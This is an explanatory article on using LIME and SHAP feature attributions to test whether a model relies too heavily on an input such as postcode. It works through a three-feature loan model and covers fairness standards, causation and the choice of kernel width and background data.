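# Using LIME and SHAP to test whether a model relies too much on particular inputs

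## What does it mean for a model to rely too much on an input?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, they give every input a positive or negative number that represents its contribution to the result. Developers and auditors use these numbers to check whether a model depends too heavily on an input chosen in advance, such as an applicant's sex or postcode. Researchers, lawyers and members of the public do not all mean the same thing by "too heavily", and what the check can establish depends on which meaning is used.

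A model here is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a number, often a probability. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs for earlier patients come close to their known outcomes. Staff can then run the network on new patients. Each input fact, such as age or a pre-existing condition, is called a feature, and the outcome the model should predict is called the target.

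An attribution is the number that a method such as LIME or SHAP gives a feature for its part in a prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat attribution as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature. They distinguish it from interpretability, which they define as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

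Attributions can be local, about one prediction (how much this patient's age counted), or global, about the model's behaviour over a whole dataset (how much age counts in general). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all in a particular case, or the other way round.

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, meaning they are applied after a model has been trained. In their general form they are also model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts model-agnostic methods with model-specific ones, which need access to the model's internals. An auditor can therefore apply a model-agnostic method to a model whose owner keeps its internals private.

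### A loan model with three inputs

Consider a lender whose model has three yes/no features. Income I is 1 if the applicant earns more than a set amount. Payment history H is 1 if the applicant has paid earlier debts on time. Postcode P is 1 if the applicant lives in one of a list of areas. The lender reads the model's score as the chance that the applicant will repay:

score = 0.1 + 0.3 I + 0.2 H + 0.2 P + 0.2 (I × P)

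In the lender's data, each feature is 1 for half of the applicants, independently of the other two, so the eight possible kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Income I | Payment history H | Postcode P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last term of the formula adds 0.2 only when income and postcode are both 1, so a favourable postcode raises the score by 0.2 for a low-income applicant and by 0.4 for a high-income one. The named variable, the feature the auditor chose before the test, is P.

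### Three questions about one variable

Someone who asks whether postcode "matters" may be asking whether this model's output depends on postcode, whether postcode predicts repayment in the data, or whether postcode has a causal effect on repayment in the world, and these questions can all have different answers.

Dependence is a property of the model alone. A model depends on P if its score changes when P changes and the other features stay fixed, as happens in the loan model. The term "model reliance" for the degree of this dependence comes from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). The paper also illustrates why reliance is specific to a single model. On one simulated dataset, several classifiers with similarly low error differ widely in how much they rely on the same variable.

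Whether a feature predicts the target is a property of the data, and a feature can be predictive in more than one sense. Ewald and colleagues distinguish between a feature being informative about the target by itself and being informative once the other features are known. In one of their examples, the target is 1 exactly when one of two coin flips, but not both, comes up heads. Knowing only one flip doesn't help predict the target, yet a perfect model must depend on both. In another example, the target equals one feature, and a second feature is a noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the target well, but a perfect model can ignore it.

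Haufe and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model gives weight to a feature that has no association with the target. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure rises with age. A good model may then need age to subtract the part of the blood pressure reading that age explains. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

In the simplest version, the measured feature X₁ equals the target Y minus a nuisance variable X₂ that is independent of Y. The best model is the sum X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the sum is 1. The model weights both features equally, although X₂ alone carries no information about Y. Its output is also independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature.

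The doubt is reasonable, but it confuses two tests. If an auditor changes X₂ in a record and keeps X₁ fixed, the output changes, but if the auditor groups real cases by X₂, the average outputs are the same. Reliance is a property of the function, and the first test is the one that checks for it. A large attribution for sex could therefore correctly reflect reliance without being evidence that the model's scores differ between men and women.

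Causation is a fact about the world outside both the model and the dataset, and SHAP's documentation warns against inferring it from the scores. In one article there, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict which of them would renew. The SHAP scores linked reporting more bugs to a higher chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. The link arose because customers who needed the product used it more, met more bugs, reported more of them and renewed anyway. Advertising had no causal effect either, but the model used advertising spend because it summarised other features that did affect renewal.

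*CAS* (2026), a paper that proposes a causal attribution score, uses two formulas to distinguish the target of LIME and SHAP from that of a causal explanation. The target of LIME and SHAP is f(x) − f_base, the gap between the model's output for a case x and a reference output, such as the model's average. This formula doesn't include any real outcome. The target of a causal explanation is E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x], the expected difference in the real outcome Y between taking action a₁ and action a₀ in cases like x.

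In the loan model, answering one question does little to answer the others. The formula and the table show that the score depends on P. They don't record who repaid, so they can't show whether P predicts repayment, let alone whether moving house would change anyone's ability to pay.

An audit for over-reliance is primarily about how much the model depends on an input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right kind of attribution varies with the application. In its credit example, attributions should be true to the model because the applicant is subject to whatever function the lender runs. In its biology example, they should be true to the data because the researcher is using the model only to learn about the organism.

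### Where the standard comes from

Judging whether a model relies too much on an input requires a standard from outside the model. Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, note that developers want a model of credit card default to favour people with a good payment history. The same model should not lower a score because of the applicant's ethnicity. The model could rely equally on both inputs, but only its reliance on ethnicity would be a fault.

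The law often determines how much reliance is too much. According to the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, the statute forbids US creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. An auditor may take such a ban to mean that any dependence on the variable is too much. Postcode is not on the list, but it attracts suspicion as a possible proxy, a feature that carries much of the same information as another variable, in this case perhaps race.

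A feature can also give away the answer. Engineers call this leakage. Information about the target gets into the training data but will be missing or meaningless when the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that exploits the number will do well in testing, because the test data contain the same leak. The acceptable level of reliance on such a feature is again close to zero, in this case because the test results won't carry over to real use rather than because of fairness.

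A model can also rely too much on a shortcut, an association that is real in the data at hand but will not hold where the model will be used. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's scores for one message highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier picked up the names of prolific posters, which would not have carried over to new messages either. Deciding whether a dependence is a shortcut therefore requires a forecast about deployment, which cannot be obtained from the model or its test accuracy.

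The remaining common standard is an expert's judgment of how much each input should matter relative to the others, which doesn't require banning any input. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would be inclined to trust a cancer diagnosis based on the tissue she found suspicious, and to dismiss a model that put weight on features with no known link to cancer. A credit officer might accept some role for postcode but object if it outweighed payment history. This standard is also the most vulnerable to the suppressor problem. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on a disease could reject a model that properly uses age to correct a blood pressure reading.

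Even with a standard, someone has to decide how much reliance is too much. Alves and colleagues call a model unfair if any sensitive feature is among the k features with the largest contributions, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen k will hide the problem.

### Judging the inputs and judging the results

Work on fairness makes a similar distinction between outcome fairness, which concerns how a model's decisions affect different groups, and process fairness, which concerns how the model reaches those decisions. In machine learning, process fairness has mostly meant which inputs the model uses.

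*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out outcome measures that compare rates of decisions, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Demographic parity is measured by the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Equal opportunity is measured by the same difference, but only among people who merit a favourable decision, such as applicants who would repay. If the lender approved every applicant the loan model scored at 0.5 or more, it would approve three of the four kinds of applicant with P = 1 and one of the four with P = 0. The demographic parity gap between the postcode groups would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Calculating the equal opportunity gap would require repayment records.

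In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues define a much-cited measure, the process fairness of a model, as the fraction of people who consider all its features fair to use. If 120 of 200 people accept all the features, the model scores 0.6. Adding a feature can never raise the score. They asked 200 online workers three questions about each feature in data on criminal defendants in Florida: whether it was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to receive a false high-risk label.

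A model's outcomes can be fair even when the process that produces them is not. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) observes that models with identical distributions of predictions may assess different groups on entirely different criteria. The lender could do this by approving applicants with P = 1 if their income is high and applicants with P = 0 if their payment history is good. Half of each group gets a loan, so the parity gap is zero, but postcode determines which test each applicant has to pass, and only an examination of the inputs would reveal this.

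Some researchers object to judging the fairness of a model's decision process by which inputs it uses. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained with a sensitive feature need not decide unfairly, and they offer a model of reoffending risk as a counterexample. They instead test whether a model applies the same decision logic to similar people in different groups by comparing the groups' attributions, mainly from SHAP. Their objection has merit because a model can take a feature as input and barely use it, and measuring reliance is one way to check for this. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) goes further and calls the focus on input features "narrow and misguided" as a reading of procedural justice. In law, procedural justice concerns the institutions around a decision, including whether people can contest it, and attributions don't measure this.

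Members of the public judge models both by their outcomes and by the features they use. In *I think this is fair* (2025), lay people assessed a loan model. Of the participants, 26 judged it by its outcomes, while four asked which features it should use. Three of the 26 also wanted to exclude features such as gender or length of residence.

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about the inputs to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail decisions. Most respondents judged half of the features unfair. In a pilot survey, 74% of the responses gave the feature's relevance, or lack of it, as a reason, and more than 40% referred to whether it causes the outcome. People disagreed a good deal, mainly about facts such as whether a feature causes reoffending. So the standard auditors use to judge attributions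 depends partly on whether a feature causes the outcome, which attributions do not show.

US lending law has recently shifted between the two approaches. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unequal results without any intent to discriminate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page gives the bureau's view that the Act does not recognise such liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and says it is unclear whether courts will agree. A National Consumer Law Center announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), reports that two organisations the center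 represents sued over the rule on 29 October. While the rule stands, the federal regulator gives less weight to gaps in approval rates and relatively more to how a lender treats particular inputs.

Suppose the lender's credit officers use the expert's standard for the loan model, and hold that where an applicant lives may affect the score but should matter less than whether the applicant has paid past debts. The auditor can submit applications and read the scores but cannot see the formula, and wants to find out whether the model relies on P more than that standard allows.

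## How do LIME and SHAP score an input?

LIME and SHAP both feed the model many altered versions of one loan application, record the outputs and reduce them to one number per feature. They differ in how they weight the altered versions and in what the numbers have to add up to. The main example is an applicant with a high income, a good payment history and a favourable postcode (I = H = P = 1), whom the loan model scores at 1.0.

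### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues based LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the idea that even a complicated function may be close to a straight line near a single case. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original near that case, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions.

The surrogate needs inputs that a person can understand, and the model's own inputs may not be understandable. A text classifier, for example, may work on long lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words. LIME therefore describes the case as a row of ones and zeros, called its interpretable representation. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present. For an image, each entry records whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. For a table, an entry is 1 if a feature has the same value as in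 the case under study, so the entry for postcode is 1 if the postcode is the same as this applicant's.

Numerical features in a table need one more step, because an altered income will almost never match the original exactly. The standard software divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data, and an entry is 1 if the altered value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. They also showed that a small change in income can produce a completely different explanation if it crosses the edge of a bin.

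LIME then generates altered versions of the case. For text, it deletes a random selection of the words. For tabular data, it draws categories as often as they occur in the training data, and for a numerical feature it picks a random bin and then a random value inside it. It draws each feature separately, so features that are correlated in the data vary independently in the samples. The model scores every sample, and LIME fits the surrogate to these scores.

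Samples close to the original case count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues give each sample z the weight

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the sample and the original case x, and σ is the kernel width. The original case has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small σ makes it fall quickly. The tabular software divides by 2σ² instead of σ², and its D² is simply the number of features whose entry has changed from 1 to 0. An income just over the edge of a bin therefore counts as being as far away as an income ten times larger.

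The surrogate g is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros. LIME chooses its coefficients to make the weighted squared loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for a sample, z′ is the sample's row of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the samples. A surrogate with hundreds of coefficients would be as hard to read as the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty that rules out any surrogate with more than K coefficients. Checking every possible set of K features would take too long, so they choose the features using the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. An ordinary weighted regression on the K chosen features then gives the final coefficients. In 2016 a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with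 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

The user makes several of these choices, or accepts the defaults. The LIME documentation gives the following for tabular data:

| Choice | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | How far from the case a sample can be and still count |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | How much the coefficients vary by chance |
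| Discretisation | Four bins per numerical feature | What counts as "the same value" |
| Number of features K | 10 | How many features get a score |
| Selection method | Depends on K | Which features get a score |
| Regression | Ridge | How strongly the fit shrinks coefficients towards zero |

By default, the software selects features by adding them one at a time if K is six or less, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso, which the original paper used, is still available. Ridge regression shrinks every coefficient slightly, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 samples and an ordinary kernel width, the result is practically the same as without shrinkage.

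The number of features LIME selects is the most important setting in an audit. If LIME drops the variable being audited at the selection stage, that variable gets no score, and a reader could mistake its absence from the chart for evidence that the model ignores it. Setting the selection method to "none" makes the software score every feature.

### LIME's scores for the loan applicant

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so the surrogate's coefficients can be worked out by hand. Suppose first that all eight profiles count equally, which is the limit of a very wide kernel. The coefficient for P is then the average score of the four profiles with P = 1 minus the average score of the four with P = 0:

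(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0)/4 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3

The same calculation gives 0.4 for income and 0.2 for payment history, and the full surrogate is

g = 0.05 + 0.4 I + 0.2 H + 0.3 P

For the applicant with I = H = P = 1, the surrogate gives 0.95, while the model's score is 1.0. The surrogate is off by 0.05 for every profile because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the I × P term. Along with the coefficients, the software returns R², a measure of fit. Here R² is 0.97, so the surrogate accounts for 97% of the variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users such an estimate of faithfulness, since a surrogate can fail if the model is strongly curved even close to the case.

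Now let the kernel narrow. Each changed feature multiplies a sample's weight by a factor q, which is 1 for an infinitely wide kernel and approaches 0 for a very narrow one. The coefficient for P becomes

0.2 + 0.2 × 1/(1 + q)

The fraction 1/(1 + q) is the weighted share of samples that keep the applicant's high income. This share affects the postcode coefficient because her postcode adds 0.4 to the score when income is high and 0.2 when it is low. With equal weights, the share is one half and the coefficient is 0.3. As the kernel narrows, the share approaches 1 and the coefficient approaches 0.4, which is how much the applicant's score would fall if only her postcode changed (1.0 − 0.6).

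The default width for three features is 0.75 × √3, or about 1.3. That makes q about 0.74 and the coefficient for P about 0.315, which is much closer to the equal-weights result than to the local one. A second applicant with a low income but the same payment history and postcode would get 0.285. The true effects of switching postcode for these two people are 0.4 and 0.2, so most of the difference between them is lost at the default width. Adding features does not fix this, because the default width grows with the number of features. A sample with half of its features changed keeps 64% of the full weight whether the model has four features or four hundred.

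If the kernel is much narrower, few samples get much weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the number of samples needed for a stable answer then rises steeply, especially with many features. They also show that some widths can make a coefficient cancel out to zero. But they proved that for a linear model LIME's scores are proportional to the model's true coefficients, and that a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

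### SHAP divides up the gap between a prediction and an average

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the base value, the model's average output when it has no information about the case (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). For the loan model, this base value is the average of the eight scores, 0.5. The applicant's score is 1.0, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among her three features.

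SHAP takes its method of division from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who work together should share the payoff when some contribute more than others, and when a player's contribution may depend on who has already joined. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

To use Shapley's answer, SHAP needs to know what the model would output if it had only some of the features. Most models cannot run with blanks in their input. An older approach, Shapley regression values, retrained the model for every subset of features, which is slow and would give an auditor the scores of models the lender doesn't use. SHAP instead keeps the lender's model and averages over the missing features. For a set S of features, called a coalition, Lundberg and Lee define the value function

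v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S]

This is the expected output of the model f, given that the features in S have the applicant's values.

The software estimates this average from background data, a set of reference inputs. It holds the features in S at the applicant's values, copies the other features from each background row in turn, and averages the model's outputs. This method assumes that the features are independent, so it can give a different result from the exact definition when they are correlated. The loan model's three features are independent, so the two results agree.

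To find v({I}), for example, the auditor fixes income at 1 and lets payment history and postcode vary as they do in the data. The four profiles with a high income have scores of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and their average is 0.7. The complete set of values is:

| Features held at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| I | 0.70 |
| H | 0.60 |
| P | 0.65 |
| I and H | 0.80 |
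| I and P | 0.90 |
| H and P | 0.75 |
| I, H and P | 1.00 |

What postcode adds depends on when it joins. If it comes first, it raises the average output from 0.50 to 0.65, a contribution of 0.15. If income is already in place, it raises the output from 0.70 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.20. No order has a better claim than any other, so the Shapley value averages over all of them:

| Order of joining | Output before P | Output after P | P's contribution |
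|---|---|---|---|
| P, I, H | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| P, H, I | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| H, P, I | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| I, P, H | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| I, H, P | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| H, I, P | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The average of the last column is 0.175, which is the SHAP value of postcode for this applicant. Income gets 0.225 and payment history 0.100, and the three add up to 0.5.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i. With M features in all,

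φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that a random order puts exactly the features in S ahead of i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature and 1/3 when S has two. For postcode, this gives 0.15/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.20/3 = 0.175, the same value as before.

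### How SHAP splits the interaction

The last term of the loan model, 0.2 (I × P), belongs to income and postcode jointly. It adds 0.2 to this applicant's score but only 0.05 to the average score, because only a quarter of applicants have both I = 1 and P = 1. SHAP therefore has 0.15 to hand out on account of this term, and it gives half to each feature:

- Income: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.075 = 0.225
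- Payment history: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.100
- Postcode: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.075 = 0.175

You can't tell from a single SHAP value how much of it comes from such joint terms. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values to separate them. The interaction between two features is what they add jointly beyond the sum of what each adds alone. For income and postcode, starting from an empty coalition, the interaction is (0.90 − 0.50) − (0.70 − 0.50) − (0.65 − 0.50) = 0.05. Each feature receives half, so postcode's SHAP value of 0.175 consists of a main effect of 0.15 and an interaction share of 0.025.

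Postcode's main effect is larger than the 0.1 from its own term in the formula, because a favourable postcode makes the bonus for having both more likely even when income is unknown. That part counts as postcode's alone. Statisticians use the name *functional ANOVA* for this way of breaking a function into an average, a main effect for each input and interactions between inputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that SHAP values in general distribute the pieces of that decomposition among the features.

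For the second applicant, with a low income but H = P = 1, the interaction works in the other direction. Her SHAP values are −0.225 for income, 0.100 for payment history and 0.125 for postcode, which add up to zero because her score of 0.5 equals the base value. A prediction can be average even when individual features have large, opposing effects on it.

### The background data set the comparison

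A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between this output and the average output over the background data. Changing the background data therefore changes the value, even if the model and the application stay the same. According to the SHAP documentation, the background data can be anything from a single reference row to the whole training set. One R package's page on RDocumentation recommends up to 500 rows of training data, and the package draws 200 at random if the user supplies none.

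The effect on the first applicant is easy to calculate:

| Background data | Base value | I | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Only profiles with a high income | 0.7 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Only profiles with a favourable postcode | 0.65 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0 |
| One profile, I = H = P = 0 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values for the same prediction. In the third row, postcode gets zero because everyone in the background data has the applicant's postcode, so filling it in changes nothing. A lender who supplied such data, deliberately or not, could hide the model's dependence on postcode. An auditor should therefore choose the background data, or at least check that the named variable varies in them, before interpreting a low score.

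### Why Shapley values and not some other division

Lundberg and Lee place both LIME and SHAP in a class they call additive feature attribution methods. Every method in this class explains a prediction with a formula of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They then ask for three properties.

Local accuracy requires the attributions and the starting value φ₀ to add up to the model's output. When φ₀ is the base value, this is equivalent to completeness, which means the attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value. SHAP's numbers for the applicant satisfy both properties: 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.100 + 0.175 = 1.0. LIME's surrogate with equal weights gives only 0.95.

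Missingness requires that any feature missing from the input get an attribution of zero. This is mostly a technical condition, and all the methods that Lundberg and Lee consider meet it.

Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature has at least as large an effect as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's attribution must not go down. Auditors need this property because without it, a lender could increase a model's dependence on postcode and see postcode's attribution fall.

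A scoring method can give a feature less credit in a model where it matters more. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees that predict a patient's risk of disease from fever and cough. In model A, the risk is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same, except that a cough adds 10, so cough matters more in model B. The Saabas method, an earlier method for trees, follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Model A splits on fever first and model B on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B. SHAP gives it 30 in model A and 35 in model B.

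Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common response was an equal split, which matches SHAP's result. This mildly supports SHAP as a description of how people assign credit, but a two-symptom puzzle is much simpler than a credit model with dozens of inputs.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the value function is fixed, only one additive method has all three properties, and its attributions are the Shapley values. They derive this from a 1985 theorem in game theory by H. Peyton Young. Shapley's original proof used slightly different requirements, and Sarpong and Commey set out its main step. Any value function can be written as a sum of simple games, each of which has a payoff only when every feature in a certain group is present. In each game, features outside the group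 contribute nothing and must get zero, while those inside it are interchangeable and must get equal shares. A feature's attribution is the sum of its shares across the games, so only one set of attributions is possible.

The loan applicant's values break down in this way. Including income in the coalition adds 0.20, payment history adds 0.10 and postcode adds 0.15. Including both income and postcode adds a further 0.05. Postcode therefore gets 0.15 plus half of 0.05, or 0.175.

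The theorem shows that only one way of dividing the payoffs of a given game satisfies the three properties, but the user still chooses the game by choosing the background data and how to fill in missing features. All four rows of the background table satisfy the properties. The properties also don't prove that splitting an interaction equally is correct. Someone who believes that the lender added the I × P term specifically to favour certain areas could reasonably attribute all of it to postcode.

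### KernelSHAP gets Shapley values from a regression

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. The loan model has 8, but a model with 20 features has more than a million, and each one requires an average over the background data. Lundberg and Lee found a cheaper route through LIME's own machinery. LIME fits an additive formula by weighted regression, and they asked which weights would make that regression return Shapley values. LIME's usual weights do not. The right ones are

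π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. There is no penalty on the number of features. For the empty coalition and the full one the formula divides by zero, which makes the weight infinite. The regression must then fit those two points exactly, so the starting value equals the base value and the attributions add up to the rest of the prediction.

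LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change, whereas KernelSHAP's are highest when nearly all the features are present or nearly all are missing. In a model with 15 features, KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one or fourteen features a weight of 1/15, and a coalition of seven or eight a weight of 1/25,740.

Lundberg and Lee explain the connection by noting that a Shapley value is a difference between two averages, the average output with the feature and the average output without it, and that least-squares regression is a way of finding averages. The reason it takes exactly these weights becomes clear from comparing two features, i and j. Suppose the regression moves a little credit from j to i. The total stays the same, and so does the fit for every coalition that contains both features or neither. Only coalitions that contain exactly one of them matter. At the best fit, the difference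 φᵢ − φⱼ is therefore a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all the coalitions S that contain neither feature.

The difference between two Shapley values is an average of the same quantities, with every size of S counting equally. An unweighted regression would give medium sizes more influence, because there are far more medium-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones. There are C(M − 2, |S|) coalitions S of a given size, and the weight on S ∪ {i} simplifies to 1 divided by M × C(M − 2, |S|), so every size has the same total weight. The differences between the regression's attributions therefore match the differences between Shapley values. Since the totals also match, each attribution equals the feature's Shapley value.

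With three features, each of the six remaining coalitions has a weight of 1/3. Replacing payment history with postcode raises the average output by 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 when income is absent and by 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 when it is present. Postcode must therefore score 0.075 more than payment history, the average of the two increases. In the same way, income must score 0.05 more than postcode. Since the three scores must sum to 0.5, income scores 0.225, payment history 0.100 and postcode 0.175.

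When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so its output is an estimate that varies from run to run. According to the SHAP documentation, the software evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature by default. For 20 features that is 2,088 coalitions, and with 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 209,000 calls to the model. An auditor who has to submit applications through a lender's website would find that impractical and may need a smaller background set.

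SHAP's software can mislead in a similar way to LIME's. Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features by default and given the rest a score of zero. If postcode ranked eleventh in a larger model, it would score 0 even though the model depends on it. Anyone auditing a specific variable should use the l1_reg setting to raise the limit or turn the selection off.

### TreeSHAP is a fast version for tree models

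Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree sends an applicant through a series of yes-or-no splits to an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees. Lundberg and colleagues devised TreeSHAP to compute SHAP values for such models without sampling coalitions.

The direct method sends each coalition down each tree separately. At a split on a feature in the coalition, it follows the applicant's branch. At a split on a feature outside the coalition, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The computation grows in proportion to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP makes a single pass through each tree and tracks what proportion of coalitions of each size would reach each leaf, because the Shapley formula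 weights coalitions by size. Its computation is proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds per explanation.

Later algorithms are faster. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one of the two factors of D from the running time, and the Python library shapiq now uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP. The SHAP documentation describes TreeSHAP as exact, and its scores are exact for a given way of handling missing features. The software offers two ways, one using the counts stored in the tree and the other using background data, and they can give different scores when features are correlated.

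TreeSHAP requires access to the model's trees, which the outside auditor of the loan model doesn't have. A developer at the lender would normally use it.

### Why the two methods give different numbers

Side by side, the scores for the first applicant are:

| Method | Starting value | I | H | P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all eight profiles as background | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 1.000 |
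| LIME, equal weights | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.950 |
| LIME, default kernel width | 0.034 | 0.415 | 0.200 | 0.315 | 0.964 |
| LIME, limit of a narrow kernel | −0.100 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

All these numbers are in the units of the model's output, which here is the probability of repayment. Postcode's SHAP value of 0.175 means 17.5 percentage points, and its LIME coefficient of 0.3 means 30 percentage points. Neither number is the share of the decision that postcode accounts for.

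LIME scores postcode at 0.3 and SHAP scores it at 0.175, mostly because they compare the applicant's postcode with different baselines. LIME's coefficient compares P = 1 with P = 0. SHAP compares P = 1 with the mix of postcodes in the background data, half of which are already 1, so the contrast is half as large. LIME's coefficient of 0.3 is exactly twice postcode's main effect of 0.15. Payment history has no interactions, so its two scores differ by exactly this factor of two.

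The remaining 0.025 comes from how the methods treat income while they vary postcode. LIME with equal weights uses high and low incomes equally often, while LIME with a narrow kernel keeps the applicant's own income. SHAP keeps the applicant's income in the half of the orders where income comes before postcode, and varies it in the other half. Its score of 0.175 is therefore the average of 0.15 (half of 0.3) and 0.20 (half of 0.4).

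Sarpong and Commey call cases like this "disagreement without error", because the attributions of one prediction differ only in that they measure different things. An auditor who found 0.3 in one report on the lender and 0.175 in another could not conclude that either was wrong, or that the model had changed. To interpret the size of a score, a reader needs to know the method, the kernel width or background data, and the unit.

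The unit is also easy to get wrong, because software can express SHAP values in log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For an applicant with a score of 0.8, the distance from the base value of 0.5 is 0.3 in probability but 1.39 in log-odds. A score of exactly 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so no finite attributions could add up to it. Many boosted-tree classifiers produce log-odds internally, and TreeSHAP explains that raw output by default.

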